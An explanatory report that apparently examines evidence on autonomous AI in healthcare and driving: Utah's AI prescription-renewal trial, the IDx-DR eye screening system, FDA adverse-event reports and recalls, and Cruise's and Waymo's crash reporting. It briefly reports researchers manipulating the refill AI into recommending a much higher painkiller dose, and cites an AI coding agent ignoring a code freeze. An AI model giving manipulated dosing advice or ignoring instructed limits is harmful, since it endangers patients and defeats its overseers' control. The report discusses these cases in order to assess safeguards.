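That account does not define "completed". A doctor had to approve every renewal in phase one, so it cannot mean that the AI sent a renewal to the pharmacy by itself. It could mean that the AI recommended a renewal. If the 72% rate from the first five months still held, the AI would have made about 830 decisions to produce 600 recommendations, and almost 1,500 requests would have ended before a decision, perhaps because the patient gave up or asked for a drug that was not on the list. "Completed" could also mean that the AI reached any decision,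 including a referral to a doctor, in which case it would have recommended only about 430 renewals at the same rate.

On either reading, fewer than 600 renewals, not 2,317, provide any evidence about safety. If the trial entered phase two in August or September, some renewals may have gone out before a doctor saw them, but the figures do not show how many.

Nonalgorithmic also reports that ten volunteer clinicians were reviewing the company's data for the state. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If these 13 belong to the group of fewer than 600, they make up more than 2% of it, close to the 3% of recommended renewals in the five-month results that neither doctor accepted.

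If a doctor stopped these 13 renewals before they reached a pharmacy, they were near misses, and phase one worked as intended. A monthly sample of 5–10% would probably have included only one of them. Some of the others might have harmed nobody, and a pharmacist might have caught a few, but the remaining risk is a good reason to keep doctors reviewing every case until the AI makes fewer such recommendations.

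### Why agreement does not measure patients' health

The doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. If that information was incomplete, the doctors and the AI could make the same mistake.

Suppose a man takes metformin for diabetes and his kidneys have become much weaker since his last appointment. This can make the drug unsafe, but he feels well and says so. The AI recommends renewal, and a doctor who reads the same answers agrees. The trial counts this as a success, although a blood test would have shown that renewal was wrong.

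Disagreement between a doctor and the AI can overstate the AI's risk. The doctor may ask for a blood test that turns out to be normal, in which case the AI's recommendation would have done no harm. Delay can also harm patients, because someone who waits two weeks for an appointment may run out of a drug that prevents strokes. A very cautious AI could therefore have an excellent agreement rate on the renewals it recommended and still leave many people without medicine.

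According to slides from the State of Utah, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the AI's judgement was not unusual, but doctors working from the same incomplete information can agree and still be wrong.

At launch, the state promised to track safety, costs, and whether patients got their medicines on time and kept taking them, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. But about three months later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no robust evidence on benefits, because most measures of them were planned for later phases.

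The state could learn much more by following patients for several months after each renewal and comparing them with similar patients who renewed through a clinic. It could count hospital visits, dangerous test results and days without medicine in both groups. Doctors renew prescriptions in a hurry, so the AI might be safer than they are even if it sometimes makes serious mistakes.

### What no reported harm in 600 renewals can show

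Utah's status page recorded no serious safety incidents in the first three months of the trial, and Doctronic has since said publicly that there were no adverse events.

Suppose each renewal independently has the same small chance, *p*, of causing a serious event. The chance of seeing no events in *n* renewals is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A record of *n* renewals with no serious events is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level, a result called the rule of three.

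For 600 renewals, the upper limit is 3/600, or 0.5%. The AI could cause a serious event in one out of 200 renewals and still have about a 5% chance of causing none in 600. If there were only 430 renewals, the limit would rise to 0.7%. The true rate may well be far lower, since most of the drugs are low risk, but the trial cannot yet show this.

This limit holds only if someone would have noticed every event. If Doctronic learns of only half of them, the limit doubles to 1%, and if it learns of one in ten, the limit is 5%. A patient with a bleeding stomach goes to hospital and may never tell the website that renewed her blood thinner. Other harms, such as slow potassium loss from a blood pressure drug, can take months to appear and may look like a new illness.

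Doctronic's claim of no adverse events is a reason to doubt that the company hears about all of them. Hundreds of people taking drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression would normally have at least a few side effects over several months, even if every prescription was correct. Doctronic may mean only that nobody reported an event caused by the AI, which is a much weaker claim.

Some patients also renewed several medicines, so the 600 renewals came from fewer than 600 people and were not fully independent. Because doctors approved the renewals in phase one, the clean record reflects their review as well as the AI's work, and it provides very little evidence of what would have happened if the AI had acted alone.

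If all 1,250 patients in the agreement's first two phases avoided serious harm, the upper limit on the rate of serious harm would fall to 0.24%, or about one in 400. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would require 30,000 renewals with no serious event, which would take more than 37 years at the pace of January to September. To detect rare harms sooner, a state would need many more patients or would have to look for early signs of danger, such as abnormal blood tests.

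### The licensing board's call to stop

Utah's medical licensing board, which advises the state on doctors' licences, learned about the trial only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the trial immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a new clinical assessment, and that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without one could stay on outdated treatment for years.

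The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal. They also promised to involve the board more. Fierce Healthcare later reported that the state and the board had set up a joint working group.

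The state medical board was right to object to being left out. Five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its results with the board, which makes the failure to consult it earlier even harder to defend. But the case for immediate suspension was weaker, because a doctor could still stop an unsafe renewal in phase one. The board's objections will matter far more when the state decides whether to begin phase two.

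Other doctors shared some of these concerns. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, criticised Utah's approach in an article reprinted as *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). He favours common standards that AI systems would have to meet before practising, much as doctors must qualify for a licence. Such standards would make companies easier to compare, but regulators would still need evidence from real use to set them.

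### The state's memo on health records

In May, Utah's AI office responded to another criticism, that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received but usually not test results or doctor's notes. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office considered three options. The first would require Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or provide a free telehealth appointment before renewing a prescription. The second would require Doctronic to recommend these steps but let patients decline, and to record their reasons. The third would change nothing.

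The office chose to let patients decline. It estimated that 22% of Utah adults had no primary care provider, so a strict requirement might exclude many of the people the trial was meant to help. It also pointed out that ordinary care often relies on incomplete records. Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills, usually without a doctor's approval or the patient's full record, and telehealth doctors often renew drugs for people they have never met.

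These are reasonable arguments against an absolute requirement, but the office also acknowledged that missing information matters most in treating long-term illness, which is what the trial covers. A pharmacist can see the patient, and an emergency refill is short-term, whereas the AI could renew the same drug several times.

The memo is also inconsistent about blood tests. It says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, and gives this as a reason not to require health records. But it also notes that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, which is on the list, and proposes requiring recent test results for some blood thinners and for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. A better rule would let patients withhold their records for low-risk drugs but require a recent test before the AI renews a drug that can become dangerous without one.

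The office proposed stricter rules for the riskiest medicines. It wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the trial and to make the AI ask about signs of bleeding before it renewed a blood thinner. Patients on these drugs would also have to see a doctor after about three months. The state later reported in slides that it had removed one drug and improved the requirements for health records.

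The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. For a patient paying $4 per renewal, the limit would almost always be $200, which would not cover a short hospital stay. The office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and exempting renewals in the trial from the damages limit.

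The slides list changes to the terms, but researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine at the end of August still described terms that capped damages and required individual arbitration, according to Nonalgorithmic. It is unclear how much protection patients gained. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI. Michelle Mello, a Stanford researcher who studied the contract, said courts have not yet worked out who is liable for this kind of error (Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*).

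### Security tests and federal law

In March, security researchers tricked the system behind the refill service into giving dangerous medical advice, including a much higher dose of a painkiller. They said weaknesses remained after they had alerted Doctronic, Axios reported. The researchers demonstrated a vulnerability but harmed no patients.

The state replied that the trial's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits prevented the AI from dispensing controlled substances. This is a good answer if separate software enforces those limits. A manipulated AI may recommend triple the dose, but a program that accepts only the dose on the existing prescription will reject the change. If the limits exist only as instructions to the AI, they are much less reliable, as Replit's AI agent showed when it ignored a code freeze. The reply also does not address people who deceive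 the system, for example to obtain medicine for someone else.

Utah cannot waive federal law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026, another edition of Perrone's article). The trial can therefore continue, but the FDA has not approved the system or vouched for its safety. A change in federal policy could end the trial even if Utah were satisfied with the results.

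### More companies and harder decisions

Utah approved other trials without waiting for this one's final results. By April it had allowed a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines. In October it announced a wider group of trials, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and brought in outside evaluators (Stevens 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The companies now include Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the effort (Bruce 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

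The acne trial allows an AI to issue a patient's first prescription, but doctors must review every case (KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026)). This is harder than renewal because nobody has already diagnosed the patient and chosen a drug. Doctronic's agreement rates are therefore little evidence of how well an AI would do it, and the doctors' review is an essential safeguard.

Mello has warned about "scope creep", in which officials accept one limited use of AI and soon allow much broader ones. Doctronic hopes to add some injectable drugs to its list and has held talks about moving into Arizona and Wyoming. Expansion could provide enough patients to detect rare harms, but only if the states count the same events and follow patients in the same way. It would be safer to add patients for the existing low-risk drugs first, and to restart the advance reviews for each new type of medicine.

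## Autonomous diagnosis and the FDA's adverse event reports

Doctors in Utah's prescription trial still check the AI's decisions, but in 2018 the FDA authorised an AI that makes a diagnosis without that check. The system, IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, and it passed a careful trial before the FDA authorised it. The evidence on medical AI after authorisation is much weaker, because much of it consists of reports of individual mishaps. These reports don't show how often doctors used a device, and they rarely establish whether its software was at fault.

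### What IDx-DR does alone

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called retinopathy, can eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of US patients with diabetes have eye exams as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR is software that checks for retinopathy at the family doctor's office. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and the software checks whether they are clear enough. If they are, it reports within seconds whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist.

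The system is fully autonomous in reading the photographs, with no doctor interpreting them. But its permission scope is narrow, since it can only return a positive result, a negative result or a request for better images. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review, says its role is to find patients who need a referral, rather than to give a final diagnosis. The FDA authorised it only for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

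A false alarm sends the patient to a specialist, who will discover the mistake. A missed case is more dangerous because the patient goes home reassured and may not be checked again until the next yearly exam.

### The trial behind the authorisation

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people at 10 primary care practices. The practices' staff, who had never photographed eyes before, operated the system after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider and more detailed images of the same patients' eyes. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images without seeing the AI's results.

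The researchers could compare IDx-DR's result with the specialists' for 819 people. The specialists found more than mild retinopathy in 198 people, and IDx-DR detected 173 of them. The trial's main estimate of sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom a test detects, was 87.2%. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, was 90.7%. The specificity figure includes a correction, because the researchers had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases.

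Both figures beat the trial's targets of 85% and 82.5%, but sensitivity did so only narrowly. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. The formal test only had to show that sensitivity was above 75%. Another 40 people lacked complete grading from the specialists, and if the AI had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

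This was still good enough to be useful. In three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, eye doctors who examined patients directly detected only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. Many of the patients IDx-DR is meant for would otherwise get no exam. The system also detected 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening retinopathy.

The value of a positive result depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have more than mild retinopathy. At the trial's accuracy, the system would refer 87 of them to a specialist and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 patients without it, so nearly half the referrals would be unnecessary.

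A negative result also rules out less than a patient might assume. The trial excluded people with blurred vision or persistent vision loss, and IDx-DR does not look for other eye diseases. It gave a negative result to 6 of the 11 people who had a possible sign of glaucoma. Clinics should therefore tell patients that the test checks for one disease and is not a full eye exam.

IDx, the system's maker, funded the trial, and the company's founder was the lead author. However, an outside company held the software and the results until the data were final, so IDx could not change either. An almost identical version of the system had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images, about ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. That gap is a strong argument for testing a medical AI with the staff and equipment that will be used in practice.

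### Results outside the trial

Later studies found larger gaps. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Only 63.4% received a grade, compared with about 96% in the US trial. Staff could not photograph 92 patients, and the system rejected the images of another 228.

Much of this difference probably comes from the procedure. Staff in the US trial could retake photographs and widen patients' pupils with eye drops, which almost a quarter of patients needed. The German study allowed no drops, and no retakes once the system had rejected an image. It also included children and people with known eye disease, whom the US authorisation doesn't cover. The study is therefore weak evidence against the trial's accuracy figures, but good evidence that a clinic can't expect the same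 results without the drops and retakes.

The patients without a grade were about 15 years older on average than the others and had worse eyesight. A clinic that treated a missing result as a negative one would not refer some of the people who most needed a specialist. In the US trial, 10 of the 33 people whose images the system rejected had more than mild retinopathy.

When the system did give a grade, it matched the eye doctor's on a four-step scale in 54% of cases. It was higher in 41% and lower in 4.8%. Hunfeld and colleagues consider the overestimates safe for patients, which is mostly right, although unnecessary referrals use up appointments that other people need. The doctor may have missed early damage in some cases of apparent overestimation. But doctors who graded the same photographs as the AI also gave lower grades than it did in 44% of cases, so missed damage is unlikely to be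 the whole explanation.

In a Dutch study, the system's sensitivity was 91% under one grading scheme and 68% under another, according to the review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 62–64%, far below the US result. A buyer given a single accuracy figure should ask which patients the researchers tested and where they drew the line between mild and serious disease.

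These studies measured agreement with specialists, not whether fewer people went blind. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* notes that the same is true of most research on AI eye screening.

### Who is liable for a missed case

The maker of IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts contractual liability for the system, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. The company has also bought insurance to cover injuries to patients, according to Imaging Technology News. American Medical Association policy likewise expects makers of autonomous AI to manage liability, as Digital Diagnostics' *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations* explains.

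This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, because a family doctor who can't interpret a retinal photograph can't catch the AI's mistake. It also gives the maker a financial reason to keep the system accurate. Doctronic, by contrast, tried to cap what patients in Utah could claim. Even when the maker is responsible, a patient who loses her sight years after a negative result may struggle to prove that the damage was already visible in the photographs.

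### How the FDA collects reports

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,600 medical devices that use AI (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* explains that most AI devices do not have to be tested on patients before they go on sale. Their makers can instead show that a device resembles one already on sale, even if the older device contained no AI. Because there is so little evidence before authorisation, what the FDA learns afterwards matters a great deal.

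One of the FDA's main sources on device problems is a public database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events to it, while patients and individual clinicians can choose to. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five if the problem needs urgent action to protect the public.

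The FDA warns that the reports often lack detail and that nobody should use them alone to assign blame. It sometimes receives several reports of one incident, while other incidents go unreported. As *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* points out, MAUDE therefore cannot show how common any type of event is. The reports can still alert the FDA to a problem worth investigating, which is their main purpose.

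### What the reports leave out

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 adverse event reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them, or 63%. The paper also states that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but this is hard to reconcile with its table, in which the four largest product categories make up 82%.

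On either figure, an average across all AI devices would mostly describe a few products. Those products are not necessarily the most dangerous, because Babic and colleagues had no count of how often each device was used, and some makers may report more diligently than others.

None of the reports gave the location of the event. 32% had no date and 30% omitted the reporter's occupation, compared with about 22% and 13% for medical devices in general. Location matters for AI in particular, because a system that works well in one hospital may do worse in another with different patients.

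Even completed fields can be misleading. The database classified two of the 943 events as deaths. Both involved users of the glucose monitor, but the reports indicated no link between the device and either death. In another case, a heart test missed a patient's disease, and the maker investigated and blamed a human analyst rather than the software.

Reuters found the same difficulty in newer data. It counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, but only about 115 mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. The other reports may have nothing to do with AI, or the people who wrote them may have been unable to tell whether AI was involved. At least 16 reports said that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had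 missed only one event. Outsiders can't check this because the company holds the data.

Some AI failures will never produce a report. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom have it. The device is badly wrong, but no single result proves it, since a patient with an 80% risk may well be healthy. Only someone who compared all 100 predictions with the outcomes would notice the error.

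A missed case of retinopathy is similar, so a lack of reports about IDx-DR would be poor evidence that it misses few cases. A clinic could learn more by sending a random sample of patients with negative results to a specialist. If the disease were as common as in the trial, a sample of 500 should include about 22 missed cases, or about 41 if the system's sensitivity had fallen to 75%.

### Recalls of AI devices

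A recall is better evidence of a fault than a single report, because the maker has decided that the product needs correcting. A recall may require only a software update, rather than the product's removal from use. Reuters cites a study in *JAMA Health Forum* that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

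Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used a different dataset and found that makers had recalled 43 of 903 devices (4.8%), including 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. This fits the idea that testing on patients catches faults early, but the numbers are small, and the difference shrank when the researchers adjusted for other features of the devices.

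The clearest pattern was that makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. Some of these recalls may have involved a battery or a cable, so an AI device was not necessarily recalled because of its AI.

Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries. They found no matching report or notice for 826 of the 903 devices. Yet makers had recalled 22 of those 826, about half of all the recalled devices.

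### A surgical device before and after AI

Reuters' investigation, published in February 2026, focuses on the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a route between two points the surgeon chooses.

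The FDA received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the change and at least 100 afterwards. The later reports describe injuries to at least 10 people by November 2025. Most of these injuries allegedly happened after the system gave surgeons wrong information about where their instruments were. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both sued, alleging that the AI had contributed.

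If the later reports cover about four years, the number rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year to about 25. Several changes other than AI could have contributed to the increase.

- **Use.** If surgeons performed nine times as many operations with TruDi, the rate per operation would not have changed at all. Reuters gives no figures for sales or operations. The earlier period also included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many hospitals postponed non-urgent surgery.
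- **Reporting.** A recall notice in 2023 asked customers to tell the company about any problems, and lawsuits may have made hospitals more alert. If the number of operations tripled and each problem became three times as likely to produce a report, the count would rise ninefold with no change in safety.
- **Duplicates.** Several reports may describe one operation.

The recall is stronger evidence of a software fault than the rise in reports is. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), the system could display the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The agency listed the cause as "Software Design Change" and counted 141 affected units. It warned of possible leaks of the fluid around the brain and damage to the base of the skull, and Reuters found reports of both kinds of injury.

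But the recall covered only certain curettes used with one version of the software, and the FDA's entry has no mention of AI. Both stroke patients were having operations in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon in the sinus, so the curette fault may not have contributed to the strokes. The same surgeon performed both operations, which makes it harder to separate the effect of the device from other causes.

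Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. It also said there was no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury. Integra is right that the reports don't prove causation, but its first statement is too strong, because many reports allege that the system showed the wrong position. Acclarent denies the claims in both lawsuits. The lawsuits may produce better evidence than MAUDE because lawyers can demand internal records, but a judge has so far kept some of the material confidential.

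The rise in reports is therefore a good reason to investigate TruDi, but weak evidence that AI made it more dangerous. A fair test would compare injuries per operation with the old and new software, preferably at the same hospitals. It would also include rival navigation systems without AI over the same years. If reports about those systems had also risen ninefold, AI would be an unlikely explanation.

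### Which devices act and which advise

TruDi only advises the surgeon, who moves the instruments. IDx-DR gives a result that no doctor at the clinic checks. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) authorised a device that goes further, a robot called Aletta that draws blood from a patient's arm without hands-on help from an operator.

| Device | What it does by itself | What people still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
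| IDx-DR | Decides whether photographs show more than mild retinopathy | Staff take the photographs, and a specialist examines patients with positive results |
| Aletta | Draws blood | Clinicians decide which patients need a blood test |
| Medtronic's heart monitors | Classify heart rhythms | Doctors decide on treatment |
| Sonio Detect, for prenatal ultrasound | Labels parts of the fetus in images | Clinicians interpret the scan |
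| TruDi | Displays the position of instruments and suggests a route | The surgeon operates |

A device that only advises can still cause severe harm if the person receiving the advice can't judge it independently. A surgeon working deep inside the sinuses may have no quick way to check the instrument position shown on the screen, and an injury to an artery can't be undone. An eye clinic has more time to correct a mistake by IDx-DR.

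### Current FDA policy on agents and monitoring

The FDA has no separate rules for AI agents in medicine. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper for comment, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which changes no policy. Most new agents use generative AI, the type behind chatbots. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way, so the paper mainly concerns future products.

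The FDA's discussion paper proposes judging risk by the harm a wrong output could cause and by how independently the software acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision and acting fully autonomously. The FDA asks whether agents need extra testing and oversight. It also says that some may not count as medical devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

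Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) first reported that the agency is considering whether to assess the competence of these products somewhat as one would a doctor's. A maker might test an agent's medical knowledge and whether it can complete a task safely, then run it alongside a hospital's normal work without letting it affect patients. These tests would suit a system that handles open-ended requests better than a single accuracy figure for one disease would.

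The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might have to repeat the tests periodically or have clinicians review a sample of cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). They may also need to detect when another company updates the underlying model. Lenz notes that the FDA has endorsed a similar exchange before but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

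A pilot called TEMPO already applies the idea to some digital devices for chronic conditions. The FDA may choose not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while the manufacturer collects and shares data on how its device performs.

Binding policy on generative AI could take years. The FDA's guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finishing that guidance and drafting guidance on generative AI. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice. The agency also has fewer experts to read them. Reuters found that one unit had lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025, and another, which worked on AI policy, had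 lost about a third of its staff. The health department says it is still recruiting.

Accepting less evidence before a device is sold would be a bad trade if later monitoring relied mainly on MAUDE reports, which miss many failures and don't show how often failures occur. It could work if manufacturers had to report how often clinicians used each version of a device and pay for independent checks of a random sample of its results, including those that raised no alarm.

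## Driverless cars: one concealed crash and millions of counted miles

US companies that run driverless taxis must report their crashes to the federal government, and one of them, Waymo, also publishes how many miles its cars drive. Together these figures give a crash rate. No comparable rate is available for bank agents, most medical devices or the physical systems in the agent registry. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. But an accurate crash rate depends on complete reports, and in 2023 a competitor, Cruise, left the worst part of a crash out of its reports. A low crash rate also doesn't rule out a specific fault, such as the one that led Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses.

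A driverless taxi is fully autonomous on the four-level scale. Nobody in the car can take over, although the car can request guidance from remote staff. Companies need permits to run one. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first allowed driverless testing and deployment in 2018. According to a background paper from the California State Assembly (2026), the DMV gave itself new enforcement tools in April 2026 and changed how it collects data.

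### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her too. Cruise maintains that its car could not have avoided the second collision.

The car detected the woman and stopped, but it misclassified the collision as a side impact when she was in front of it. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. She was severely injured, Fortune (2024) reported.

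A driverless car that hits a person should stay where it is until someone confirms that moving is safe. Pulling over is very dangerous if the person is under the car. A human driver would probably get out to look, but a driverless car can't do that. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision, because a stationary car blocks traffic and may cause another crash. After hitting a person, though, the car should wait, because a blocked lane is much easier to undo than an injury.

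### What Cruise told the regulators

The next day Cruise shared a video of the crash with the mayor's office and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, among others. It initially told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman but did not mention that the car had dragged her.

The DMV says that Cruise played it a video that ended before the dragging, and that it learned about the rest later from another government agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Luu reports these claims in a summary of the investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired.

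The law firm's report gave a more charitable explanation, that Cruise initially believed it had shown California regulators the part with the dragging (Fortune, 2024). The report still criticised Cruise's managers for poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that the report covers none of GM's internal discussions. He also notes that Cruise mentioned the dragging in a report it sent NHTSA after 30 days.

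There is strong evidence that Cruise concealed the dragging. Cruise left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA, although its staff already knew about it, and in November 2024 the company admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. An internet problem or a misunderstanding might explain why a regulator missed part of a video, but not why the written reports omitted the dragging.

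Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 in that case, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, which also oversees taxi services. These fines were small for a company backed by GM, and losing its permits did far more damage. Cruise removed many of its leaders and cut its workforce by 24%, and GM stopped funding its taxis in December 2024. If Cruise had reported the dragging on the first day, the DMV might still have suspended the permits, but Cruise would have had a much better chance of getting them back.

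### The federal crash-reporting order

Cruise filed its false report under NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021. The order applies to driverless cars and to driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a human supervises. A company must report certain crashes if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the impact.

Operators of driverless cars must promptly report serious crashes, including any in which someone dies or goes to hospital, or in which the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. They must report less serious crashes monthly.

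NHTSA relaxed these rules in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash instead of one, and they can leave out minor crashes unless the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the changes significantly eased some duties but left the basic structure intact. The longer deadline may make first reports more accurate, since companies have more time to work out what happened. It would not have fixed Cruise's report, because Cruise knew about the dragging and left it out.

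The new damage threshold makes trends harder to follow. If a company reported 100 minor crashes in the months before the change and 70 afterwards, its driving may not have improved. Comparisons of crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags are more reliable because companies had to report them both before and after the change.

These reports are much better evidence than the FDA's reports on medical devices, because every operator has the same duty to report and a crash is easier to recognise than a wrong diagnosis. But NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash, so some of its totals exceed the number of crashes. The data also don't include how far the cars drove. And the order covers only crashes, so a car that drives past a school bus and hits nobody will not appear in the data.

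The order was due to expire in April 2026. Mondaq described NHTSA's plan to turn it into a permanent rule, and NHTSA has since filed to keep collecting the reports.

### Waymo's crashes per mile

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, compares its crash reports with police records of crashes by human drivers. Its latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports these rates per million miles:

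| Outcome | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

The human benchmark is the rate at which ordinary passenger vehicles crash in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it for where its cars drive, because busy districts have more crashes than quiet suburbs. It also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police.

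The count includes every injury crash in which something hit a Waymo that was moving or stopped in traffic, regardless of fault. It covers injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars.

Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, compared with the roughly 1,023 that human drivers would have had over the same distance at the benchmark rate. The reduction varies a lot by type of crash.

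| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles moving side by side | 68 | 12 |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Involving a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Rear-end crashes fell least, by 48%, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A likely reason is that a car can do little to stop another driver from hitting it from behind. But if Waymo's cars brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them, better software could prevent some of these crashes.

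Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for its crash rates with a standard method for counts of rare events. For 182 crashes, the interval is about 0.58 to 0.78 injury crashes per million miles, which is a reduction of 79% to 85% if the human rate is exactly right. The 95% reduction in serious injuries is based on only three crashes, compared with an expected 58, so its interval is wider, at roughly 85% to 99%.

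These intervals cover only chance. They don't allow for a poor choice of benchmark or for mistakes in the data.

### The same 182 crashes with and without miles

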